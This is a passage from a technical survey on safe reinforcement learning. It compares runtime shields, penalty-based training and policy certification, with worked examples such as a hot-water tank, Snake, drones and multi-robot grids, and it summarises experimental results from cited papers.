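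Training also teaches an agent little about rare situations. If a situation arises once in 100,000 episodes and training lasts 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that the agent never meets it. A table of estimates then still holds its starting values for that situation, and a neural network extrapolates from its training data. Differences between the simulator and the real world add more untested situations. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this gap between simulator and real world as one reason a finished policy may violate its safety constraints on a real robot.

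*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) measured how often this happens by simulating trained neural-network policies on eight control systems. The policies broke the safety rule on all eight, in 7.9 percent of runs on average.

A single violation in deployment shows that a policy does not always follow the rule, but a record without violations is much weaker evidence that it does. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the policy breaks the rule in fewer than one run in 1,000. The test conditions must also resemble those in which the agent will work.

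### What it takes to certify a trained policy

Model checking can give a reward-trained policy a guarantee that testing cannot, because a model checker is a program that examines every behavior a model allows. Once training ends, the policy fixes the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state. With no decisions left, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state at random. The checker combines the chain with the safety automaton and searches for a path to the error state. If no path exists, the policy never breaks the rule in the model. Otherwise, the checker can calculate the probability of a violation.

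The checker needs the safety automaton, the policy, and a model of how the agent's actions change the labels. The bolt already contains the automaton but not the model. The policy is easy to supply if it is a table, but harder if it is a large neural network, because someone must evaluate the network in every state of the model or use software that proves properties of networks.

De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can formally check a policy only after linking the features the agent observes to the features the bolt uses. For the party robot, that means describing which guest sits where, how old each one is and what happens when the robot hands over a glass.

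In the tank example, suppose training produced a policy that opens the valve whenever it has been closed for three seconds and the level is below 95 liters. The checker finds a run in which the agent opens the valve at 94.5 liters and the level rises to 96.5, 98.5 and 100.5, and it reports that run as a counterexample. A policy that follows the three-second rule, opening the valve below 60 liters and closing it above 60, would pass if the tank starts at a moderate level.

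The check requires the same kind of model as a shield, so a designer who chose the bolt to avoid writing a model still has to write one. The system can then run without a shield, which may matter if the shield would be too slow or too large for the device. The certificate covers only the policy that the checker examined, so any further training, even a few episodes, requires another check.

### A shield in service

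A shield gives the same guarantee in deployment as in training, for any policy, as long as it keeps running. In experiments on eight control systems, two methods of building a shield each reduced violations from 7.9 percent of runs to none, without retraining the policies.

The starting state matters more in deployment than in training, because the designer no longer chooses it. A restart can void the guarantee even if the physical system is in a safe state. For example, the tank's controller might lose power one second after the agent opens the valve, then come back on immediately. If the shield restarts in the state for a valve that has been open for at least three seconds, it will let the agent close the valve too early. To prevent this, the designer can store the shield's state in permanent memory, or have the shield start with every valve state consistent with the sensor readings and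 allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

The shield must also finish its calculation before the agent acts. Looking up an action in a finished table takes almost no time, but some shields calculate the risk while the system runs. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes such a shield for a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each time the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield calculates how likely a collision is for each direction at the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds in the worst case. The paper gives no upper limit on the calculation time, so it recommends the method only where the agent can wait.

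### What happens when the shield comes off

A designer may want to drop the shield after training because it is too slow, because it is so cautious that it blocks useful actions, or because the agent seems to have learned the rule after training under the shield for a long time.

The 2022 Snake study tested this idea directly. In the game, a player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off the other snake. The authors trained agents with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps in four settings:

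- without a shield
- with a strict shield that blocked any direction with a collision risk above 1 percent
- with the same strict shield, plus a penalty of −100 for each blocked direction
- with a lenient shield that blocked only risks above 50 percent, plus the same penalty

A shield with penalties is called "informed" because its penalties show the agent which actions are unsafe. The agent receives these penalties whenever it enters a state with blocked actions, even if it would not have chosen those actions.

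The experiments used two kinds of agent. The reckless agent earned 100 for a win, including a win by cutting off the other snake, which gave it a reason to take risks. It lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. During training, all three shielded versions earned more reward than the unshielded one. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 more with the strict shield.

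| Training of the reckless agent | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield | Average reward without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 60.3 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 45.1 |

In tests without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. Removing the shield reduced its wins by 43, compared with 208 for the agent trained under the strict shield and 143 for the agent that also received penalties. With the shield on, all four agents performed almost equally well, and the differences are small enough to be chance.

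Wins are only an indirect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose because its opponent eats faster. But the paper also reports collisions in 1,000 unshielded games after every 10,000 training steps, and the agent trained without a shield did better on that measure too. The table gives one result per setting, with no repeated training runs, so part of the gap may be due to luck in training.

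The conservative agent received no reward for cutting off its opponent and concentrated on apples. The results were broadly the same, except that after removal, the strict shield with penalties led to significantly fewer violations than the other shields did. Telling the agent what it may not do therefore helped, but not reliably. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a shield has to stay on during deployment to guarantee safety.

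The paper offers a different explanation for each type of shield. If a shielded agent receives no penalties, it never learns that a blocked action is bad, so the action may look like a good alternative. If it does receive penalties, they are for moves that could lead to a collision later, while an unshielded agent is also penalized for moves that immediately cause one. The paper suggests that this longer gap between the penalty and the crash makes the rule harder to understand.

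Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that penalizing corrections does not provide a guarantee in robotics either. They do not consider an agent's dependence on the filter a problem as long as the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the robot's policy learns to cooperate with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections.

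Carr and colleagues got a better result when they removed the shield during training instead of after it. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000. Then they either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations across the six grid worlds.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
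|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Both groups that started with a shield ended up safer than the group that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. The most likely reason is that these agents kept learning after the shield began to lift. They experienced the consequences of unsafe actions, as a reward-trained agent does, but they already had a policy that reached the goal. The tasks also differed, since rewards in these grid worlds are so rare that an unshielded agent often fails to learn the task, while the unshielded Snake agent learned to play well.

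The total number of violations understates how poorly the sudden switch-off worked. All 1,867 happened in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47 percent, compared with 63 percent for the agent without a shield. Gradual removal worked far better but did not eliminate violations. Carr and colleagues recommend removal mainly when a shield is too cautious and a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

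### Building the shield into the policy

The most recent work on removing the shield comes from robotics, where a shield for a whole team can be slow. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trains teams of robots to reach their goals without colliding. For 20 robots, the shield takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and requires the position and intended action of every robot. The trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot senses.

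Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, collided in 98 percent of episodes when the filter it had trained with was removed. Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. Action aliasing leads the algorithm to overvalue unsafe proposals, and the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape from one. The second cause may explain why penalties were not enough in Snake, because a penalty corrects the estimated value of a blocked move but gives the agent no experience of the positions that move would lead to.

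The designers address each cause separately. The policy learns only from actions the robots actually carried out, so it never assigns a value to an unsafe proposal. The designers also generate artificial near-collisions, compute the filter's output for each, and train the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

The resulting policies that sense their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes run without a filter. Policies from an earlier method, which trains with a filter and adds rewards for keeping a distance, collided in up to 44 percent of episodes in the same scenes. Versions of the newer policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 percent of episodes in the most crowded scenes. A policy trained with three robots also worked in larger teams, but it stayed free of collisions only in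 teams of up to eight robots.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy can stray. Let h be the distance between two robots beyond the required minimum, which includes a safety margin. The filter lets h shrink no faster than α × h, where α is a constant, so the robots slow their approach as they get closer. If the policy exceeds this speed limit by at most v at every step, then

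h ≥ −v / α

at all times, for robots whose speed the policy controls directly and which start at a safe distance. Errors therefore don't build up. With α = 2 per second and v = 4 centimeters per second, the robots intrude at most 2 centimeters into the margin. If the margin is 5 centimeters, they never touch.

This would be a hard guarantee if someone could show that v holds in every state the robots reach. Training shows only that the excess is small on average over the artificial situations. To get from there to the deployed system, the proof assumes that the robots visit no group of situations more than C times as often as training sampled it. The probability that two robots collide at a given step is then at most

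C × (average of the squared excess) / (α × margin)²

If C is 10 and the average squared excess is 1, meaning a typical excess of 1 centimeter per second, the values above give a bound of 10 × 1 / 10² = 10 percent per step, which is too weak to certify anything. A typical excess of 0.1 centimeters per second lowers the bound to 0.1 percent, but a flight of several thousand steps would still need a much smaller one. Such a certificate therefore depends on how closely the policy imitates the filter and how well the artificial situations match the real ones.

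## When the environment model is uncertain, partial or missing

A shield's guarantee holds only for behaviour that its model includes. If the inflow of the hot-water tank can reach 2.5 liters per second instead of the assumed 2, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 92.5 liters, and the tank can overflow three seconds later even though the shield classed every action as safe.

### Noticing a wrong model and falling back

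As the previous section described, a contradiction between the labels and the abstraction can reveal the error before the harm occurs. Here the level rises by three one-liter bands in the first second, which triggers an alarm. At a steady 2.5 liters per second, the alarm always comes within two seconds.

The alarm is useful only if some action can still prevent the harm. Here the fallback is to close the valve at once. That breaks the three-second rule and wears the valve, but the tank doesn't overflow. The shield would never do this, because the safety game treats a worn valve and a flooded room as equally bad. The designer has to decide beforehand which part of the rule to give up first.

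Könighofer and colleagues also suggest a fallback that allows only the safest available action. After a contradiction, a predefined action is the better choice, because the model used to rank actions by safety has just proved wrong.

When observations contradict the model, someone has to correct it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive shield, built by Pranger and colleagues, that does part of this automatically. While the system runs, it refines the abstraction, re-estimates the probabilities and periodically computes a new shield. This repairs the model after an unexpected event but cannot prevent the first one, and it does not fix errors that cause no contradiction.

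### When the probabilities are known

Some dangers are rare but too serious to ignore, such as a sensor that fails once in 10,000 readings. A model that leaves out the failure is too optimistic. A safety game that includes it lets the environment break the sensor at every step, which may leave the agent with no safe action. A probabilistic shield instead uses the actual probabilities and forbids an action only if its risk is above a limit.

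The calculation covers a fixed number of future steps, because over an endless run even tiny risks add up to near certainty. A risk of 0.1 percent per step comes to 2 percent over 20 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from s within h steps. It is 1 for a bad state, and 0 for any other state when h = 0. Otherwise

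x(s, h) = minimum over actions a of [ sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1) ]

The sum in brackets is the risk of action a. Computing it for every state takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose a robot is on a slippery path beside a drop. If it walks along the edge, it falls with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays at the edge. If it steps away, it falls with probability 0.01 and is otherwise out of danger. With one step left, the lowest risk at the edge is 0.01. With two steps left, walking along the edge has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 if the robot then steps away. A shield that limits this risk to 0.1 allows the robot to walk along the edge, while a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks it.

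A fixed limit can block everything. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and the limit is 0.1, the agent has nothing left to choose. The 2020 work on online shielding avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one. It allows action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest risk, so the safest action always passes. However, if the lowest risk is zero, only actions with zero risk pass, whatever the value of δ.

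### Four small risks that add up to a large one

Both kinds of limit apply to one decision at a time, but the designer usually cares about the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses at each of four steps between A, which is always safe, and B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must not exceed 0.1.

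The agent meets this requirement if it takes B at most once. But consider a shield that checks each step afresh. At the first step, B has a risk of exactly 0.1, since the agent could take A from then on, so the shield allows it. If nothing bad happens, the agent is at the second step, where the same calculation gives 0.1 again. The shield allows B every time, and an agent that takes it every time reaches a bad state with probability

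1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344

The calculation assumes at each step that the agent will be careful from now on, but nothing ensures that it will be. The designer has three options.

| Treatment of B | Highest total risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow B whenever the agent could still stay within the limit by being careful afterwards | 34.4% | The agent may exceed the limit |
| Allow B once, then block it | 10% | The shield needs a memory, and blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm |
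| Never allow B | 0% | In other environments, this treatment can block every action even though a safe policy exists |

Könighofer and colleagues check each step without memory of earlier ones, and acknowledge that the shielded agent may then violate the specification. They describe using memory as conservative and hard to compute.

### What no probabilistic shield can do

The shield for the tank is both safe and minimally interfering. With a risk limit between 0 and 1, a shield can't always be both. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for every such limit there is a five-state environment in which no shield both keeps every agent within the limit and avoids interfering with any safe agent.

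The proof uses a coin flip that sends the agent to a left or a right room, each with a harmless door and a fatal one. The limit on the risk of death is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5, so it is safe, while an agent that would take both fatal doors dies for certain. Suppose the agent is in the left room and reaches for the fatal door. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe agent that would take only the left fatal door. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal door in the right room to protect the agent that would take both, and so interferes with the safe agent that would take only the right one. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, but the risk also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

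Heck and colleagues respond with two simple shields that make opposite assumptions about the unseen branches. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

added risk = sum over steps of (probability of getting this far) × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it)

In the four-step example, the first B adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is within the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. This is the option with memory, and it works here because an agent that makes no random choices has only one way to survive the four steps. It fails in the two rooms because each fatal door adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows both and the total risk is 1.

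The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unseen branches, so it allows a risky choice only after careful choices have lowered the worst-case risk to the limit. In the four-step example, the worst case is 34.4 percent, so careful choices must first remove 24.4 percentage points. Choosing A at the first three steps removes 7.3, 8.1 and 9.0 points, which is exactly enough, and the shield then allows B at the last step only. In the two rooms, it blocks both fatal doors. The limit always holds, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments this shield was barely more permissive than one that allows no avoidable risk.

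A better compromise is a shield that allows one of the fatal doors but not the other. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it couldn't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. Their online method builds towards a saturated shield gradually. In the first episode, the shield allows only the lowest-risk actions and records each choice it blocks, along with the history before it. After the episode, it adds these choices to the list of allowed choices one by one, keeping each only if no agent could then exceed the risk limit. The additions must wait until the episode ends because changing a shield during a run can allow unsafe policies.

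The agents in the table were trained for reward alone. The strict shield allows no avoidable risk, and its measured risk was 0 in every row. The step-by-step shield allows any choice that raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a fixed amount.

| Environment | Risk with no shield | Limit | Choices allowed, strict | Step-by-step: risk, choices allowed | Online: risk, choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
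| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 5% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Small drone map | 24.0% | 20% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Large drone map | 91.2% | 20% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The step-by-step shield often acted either like the strict shield or like no shield. It worked very well on the large drone map, but this was not guaranteed. The online shield stayed within the limit everywhere.

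The guarantee requires memory and data. The strict shield used about 10 megabytes or less, and the online one used 72 to 432. The online shield was also slower, at 700 to 1,800 queries per second compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the strict one, but still fast enough for most uses. A version built from logged runs needed about 40,000 additions in most environments to get near its final permissiveness. All of these shields also assume that the designer knows every probability exactly.

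### When the probabilities are only known as ranges

Designers usually estimate probabilities from samples, and a shield that treats the estimates as exact can be badly wrong. For example, if action B fails with probability 0.1, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 simulator trials will show no failures. The estimated failure probability is then zero, and the shield treats B as harmless.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. For 10 failures in 100 tries, the 95 percent range is about 4.9 to 17.6 percent. For 100 failures in 1,000 tries, it narrows to 8.2 to 12.0 percent. The shield assumes the worst probability within each range.

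The shield tracks a risk budget, which starts at the limit for the whole run. At each step the agent chooses an action and also declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

worst-case expected budget at the next step ≤ current budget

A state where the agent has broken the rule requires a budget of 1, and every other state requires a budget of at least the lowest risk achievable from there. If the limit is 0.15 and B's failure probability is at most 0.12, a successful B leaves a budget of (0.15 − 0.12) / 0.88 ≈ 0.034, which is too little to take B again. With a limit of 0.1, the shield never allows B.

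Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts is safe for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that the best policy it accepts earns practically as much as the best safe policy, provided the safety abstraction doesn't merge different histories. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because its shields use only the choices the agent has made so far, whereas this shield makes the agent commit in advance. Before the coin flip, the agent must declare a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, and either declaration meets the limit of 0.5.

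The designer gets the ranges by sampling every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, in a simulator that can start from any state. Failures in the simulator do no harm, but a designer who has only the real system can't collect data this way. The simulator only has to model the safety abstraction, so it can leave out features that affect only the task.

No number of samples can prove that something never happens. The designer must therefore either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. With 100 states, four actions and a minimum probability of 1 percent, ruling out an overlooked transition at an overall confidence of 95 percent takes about 1,400 samples per state-action pair, even for an action that always leads to the same next state. That is roughly 570,000 samples over all 400 pairs.

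In experiments on media streaming, a grid with colored bombs and Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety level at every sample size for which a shield could be computed. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of that level at small and moderate sample sizes. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, too few samples made the ranges so wide that no robust shield existed. As the number of samples per pair grew towards 20,000, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to detect a risk of a few percent, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

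### When the agent has to learn the dynamics

If there is neither a model nor a simulator, the shield has to learn from the same steps as the agent. Recovery-based shielding makes this manageable with a backup policy, a second controller dedicated to safety. The shield then only has to check whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action, without predicting everything the agent might do later.

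*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this to continuous systems, such as a cart that balances a pole. The designer supplies a simple linear controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system forever. The dynamics are unknown, so the method learns them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction.

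1. It predicts the state after the agent's action, and then the states that would follow over the next N steps if the backup controller took over.
2. Around each predicted state it draws a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The region is larger where the model has little data.
3. It allows the action if all the regions avoid the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the backup controller's home region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

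If the chance of error is at most ε at each step, the chance of any error over T steps is at most T × ε. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the probability of staying safe is at least 90 percent. This bound assumes smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model whose errors stay within their stated margins, and prediction errors that roughly follow a bell curve.

At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all tests on ten tasks, averaged over five runs. It earned the highest return among the perfectly safe methods on seven of them. Early in training, the model was not yet well calibrated and the agent violated the rules, so the safety guarantee does not cover that period.

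The method also depends heavily on its backup controller. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright and learned nothing about hopping.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to safety rules given as automata. It also trains the backup policy, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. The backup policy works on pairs of environment state and automaton state, and learns to minimize the probability of ever reaching the error state. The shield allows the agent's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below that step's share of the total risk limit.

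| Mode | How it obtains the risk | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Counts observed transitions and calculates it from the estimates | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Learns it directly, as Q-learning learns returns | In the limit of endless learning |

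All three assume that the danger of an action becomes apparent within a known number of steps, just as a car that can no longer stop will soon hit the obstacle.

The number of visits required is very large. For 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerated error of 0.01, the formula gives around 900 million visits, before a constant factor, to each state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. No designer will wait that long, so in practice the model-based mode has to rely on experiments rather than on its theorem.

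The main theorem's conditions also don't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit ε. They require the backup policy's risk from the start to be below ε and the shares for the individual steps to add up to at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an episode has two steps, each with a share of 0.05. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.09, so the shield hands control to the backup policy, which takes that risk. At the second step the agent proposes an action with a risk of 0.045, and the shield allows it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.045 ≈ 0.13, which exceeds ε. The bound holds if the backup policy's starting risk and the shares together add up to at most ε. The original conditions are enough when the backup policy's starting risk is zero.

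Equal shares are safe but leave some of the allowed risk unused. In the four-step example, each step would get 0.025, so the shield would never allow B. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also use a running budget, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each action and adjusts the remainder once the agent has taken the action safely.

The exact mode of *RECREG* and an earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which uses risk budgets and known probabilities, both met the safety requirement on four tasks, within statistical error. *RECREG* earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with colored bombs. In theory the budget shield loses no reward, but the agent must declare a budget for every possible next state, which gives it many more choices to learn about.

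Both learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all of the small environments, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined the method with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural-network model of its environment, and tested it on the video game Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which requires an automaton with 31 states. The agent earned more reward than agents trained with the other safety methods and had a low violation rate, but the theorems for the small environments extend to neural networks only if the learned model is accurate enough.

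*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) presents a method that needs neither a transition model nor a backup policy. The designer writes rules for single moves, such as "don't enter a cell with a pedestrian", and supplies a set of options, which are fixed routines like "drive to the next intersection on the left". The method learns how likely each option is to finish without breaking a rule. It then multiplies the agent's probability for each option by that estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1.

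Weighting the agent's action probabilities by estimated safety makes unsafe actions less likely but rules them out only if their estimated safety is zero. If the agent would turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the estimated safety is 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, it will still turn left 31 percent of the time. In a simulated city where the car sometimes repeats its last move, the method reduced violations by 75 percent compared with a shield that looks one move ahead. With estimates learned before training, the reduction was 98 percent. These figures assume correct rules and noise-free sensors.

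### When part of the state is hidden

So far the shield has had access to the model's current state. When it doesn't, it can work like the shield for delayed labels and allow only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. After each step, it replaces each possible state with all the states that could follow it, then removes those that contradict the new observation.

The tank shows why the observations are essential. If the level sensor fails when the level is exactly known, the range of possible levels widens by 2 liters for each second the valve is open and by 1 liter for each second it is closed. The safe range from 1 to 99 liters is 98 liters wide, so after at most 98 seconds no action is safe at every possible level. A crude sensor can prevent this if its readings keep narrowing the range.

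Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the best policy under partial observation is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. One can still compute a correct shield by blocking some actions that are in fact safe.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) measures this caution for several robots that must not enter the same cell. The robots cannot communicate, and each sees only the cells within a certain distance. Each robot's shield tracks the situations that fit what that robot has seen. The designer must supply a full description of the possible moves and observations.

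The table shows robots that choose at random among the actions their shields allow, on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield fails when it can't find an action that is safe in every situation its robot might be in.

| Robots | View | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
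| 2 | Own cell only | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The robots never collided, but with a narrow view the shield often ran out of safe actions. A robot then needs a fallback, as it would after a contradiction, and standing still isn't always safe because another robot may move into its cell. A second, more conservative shield never failed, because it mostly kept the robots in place. Under this shield, two robots with a view of two cells reached their targets only 5.1 percent of the time.

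### What rewards offer instead

Reward-based restraint needs no probabilities, ranges, backup controller or list of possible observations, but the designer can estimate the remaining risk only by testing.

Several of the same experiments include agents trained with penalties. Yang and Yoshida trained two robots on a 3-by-3 grid with a penalty for collisions. The collision rate fell faster than without the penalty but stayed above zero, while the shielded robots never collided. In Ascari and colleagues' city simulation, the penalized agent learned the task on the smaller map but had about five times as many violations as the agent whose option shield learned during training. On the larger map, the penalized agent had few violations but failed to learn the way to the goal.

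Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty automatically while the expected cost is above a limit, varied even more. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests on ten continuous tasks, one such method was perfectly safe on one task and never safe on four others. On one of those four, it broke the rule in every test and so earned a reward of 34.2, compared with 22.9 for the shielded agent.

The continuous-control comparison favors the shield, which received a working backup controller and its home region, while the penalized agents received nothing comparable. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The learned shields also allow violations while their estimates are poor, so they lose their clearest advantage over penalties.

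A simulator narrows the gap between shields and penalties. De Giacomo and colleagues already assume one for training with a restraining bolt. If it can start from any state, and the states that matter for safety are few enough to sample, it can also supply the ranges for a robust shield, which comes with a bound. If there are millions of such states and each action needs more than a thousand samples, the designer may be unable to build that shield, though adding a penalty is no harder than before.

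## What each method costs in task performance

A drone that must keep clear of buildings takes longer to deliver its packages, whichever method enforces the rule, so part of the lost return comes from the rule itself. The rest comes from the method, because a shield can also block harmless actions, and a penalty can keep the agent from learning its task at all.

### What to measure

Four numbers describe the cost of enforcement:

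- the task return of the finished policy
- the number of environment steps the agent needs to reach that return
- the number of violations, during training and afterwards
- how often the shield intervenes, if there is one

Many experiments instead plot the reward the agent learns from, which includes the penalties for breaking the rule. The size of the penalty can then decide which agent looks better, even if neither changes its behaviour. Suppose one delivery agent earns an average task return of 9 but takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 percent of its runs, while another keeps to the permitted route and earns 8. With a penalty of 5 per violation, the first agent's average reward is 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is higher than the second agent's. With a penalty of 20, it is 7, which is lower.

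The count of training steps should include the data used to build the shield. One version of Ascari and colleagues' option shield allowed almost no violations in 500,000 training steps on the larger city map, but it had learned its safety estimates from other steps beforehand. Checking each move with a shield also increased computing time on that map, from 100 to 182 seconds per 100,000 steps for an agent that chose single moves.

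The number of interventions shows how much the agent relies on the shield, but it is a poor measure of task performance. Markgraf and colleagues counted interventions for the A2C agents from the earlier comparison of penalty weights. A moderate penalty for corrections reduced the average from 170 to 0.5. With a penalty four times as large, the average was 39 and the return was −156. An agent with the shield built into its policy needed a similar number of interventions at one setting, 28, but its return was −8.

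### The cost of the rule and the cost of the method

Two differences separate the costs:

cost of the rule = best task return without the rule − best task return that keeps the rule

cost of the method = best task return that keeps the rule − task return the agent actually earns

In the earlier example of two routes to a goal worth 10, the forbidden route is worth 7.29 and the permitted one 4.78, so the rule lowers the return by 2.51, which no method can recover. Now suppose a shield built from a coarse model also blocks the permitted 8-step route and leaves only a 12-step one. The agent earns 10 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 3.14, so the shield lowers the return by another 1.64, which a better model would recover.

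The second difference makes sense only for an agent that keeps the rule. An agent that still breaks it can earn more reward than the best compliant policy, which would make the method's loss in task performance negative.

In large environments, nobody knows the highest return an agent can get without breaking the rule. Experimenters usually compare agents with each other instead, which hides any loss in performance that all the agents share.

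### The first head-to-head tests

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded agents with penalized ones on four kinds of task. On the 9-by-9 grid with bombs, a robot had to visit colored regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. It earned a reward for completing the tour. The experiment had three agents:

- an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty for violations
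- an unshielded agent with a large penalty
- an agent with a post-posed shield, which ranked three actions at each step and paid a fine when the shield corrected it

The shielded agent and the agent with the ordinary penalty both reached the maximum reward, and the shielded agent got there faster. The agent with the large penalty never reached it. This fits the finding that very large penalties slow learning, but the plotted reward includes the penalties, so the agent may have found a worse tour, or it may have found the same tour and kept being penalized for occasional violations.

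The shield reduced task performance on the 15-by-9 grid, where some shielded agents settled on a worse route. The shield's model of that grid was exact, so the loss came from how the agents learned rather than from an over-cautious model.

The simulated car received a reward for each step it drove clockwise around the block and a penalty for driving the other way. If it crashed, it also received a penalty and had to restart. The shielded car, which received no penalty when the shield corrected its actions, learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed.

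In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing when it had enough oxygen but no divers. The agent saw only the images on the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield had no measurable effect on the agent's performance.

For the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues designed an energy cost function with several local minima, where a learner can get stuck. The agents they trained with Q-learning and with Sarsa all reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones did so much faster.

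Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in these tests. However, the tasks favored shielding. Hitting a wall rarely helps an agent reach its goal, so the rules themselves did little to reduce performance.

### A drone in the wind

The rule reduced task performance in a 2025 experiment by Könighofer and colleagues. A drone had to deliver a package without crashing into a building. In each cell of the grid, the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone in a fixed direction. Three agents trained with preemptive shields, which limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 3 and 5 percent respectively, and a fourth trained without a shield.

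| Agent | Learned route | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest and narrowest path between the buildings | Lower than with a limit of 3 or 5 percent |
| Limit of 3 or 5 percent | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Highest, and learned fastest |
| Limit of 0 | Long detour around a building | Lower than with a limit of 3 or 5 percent |

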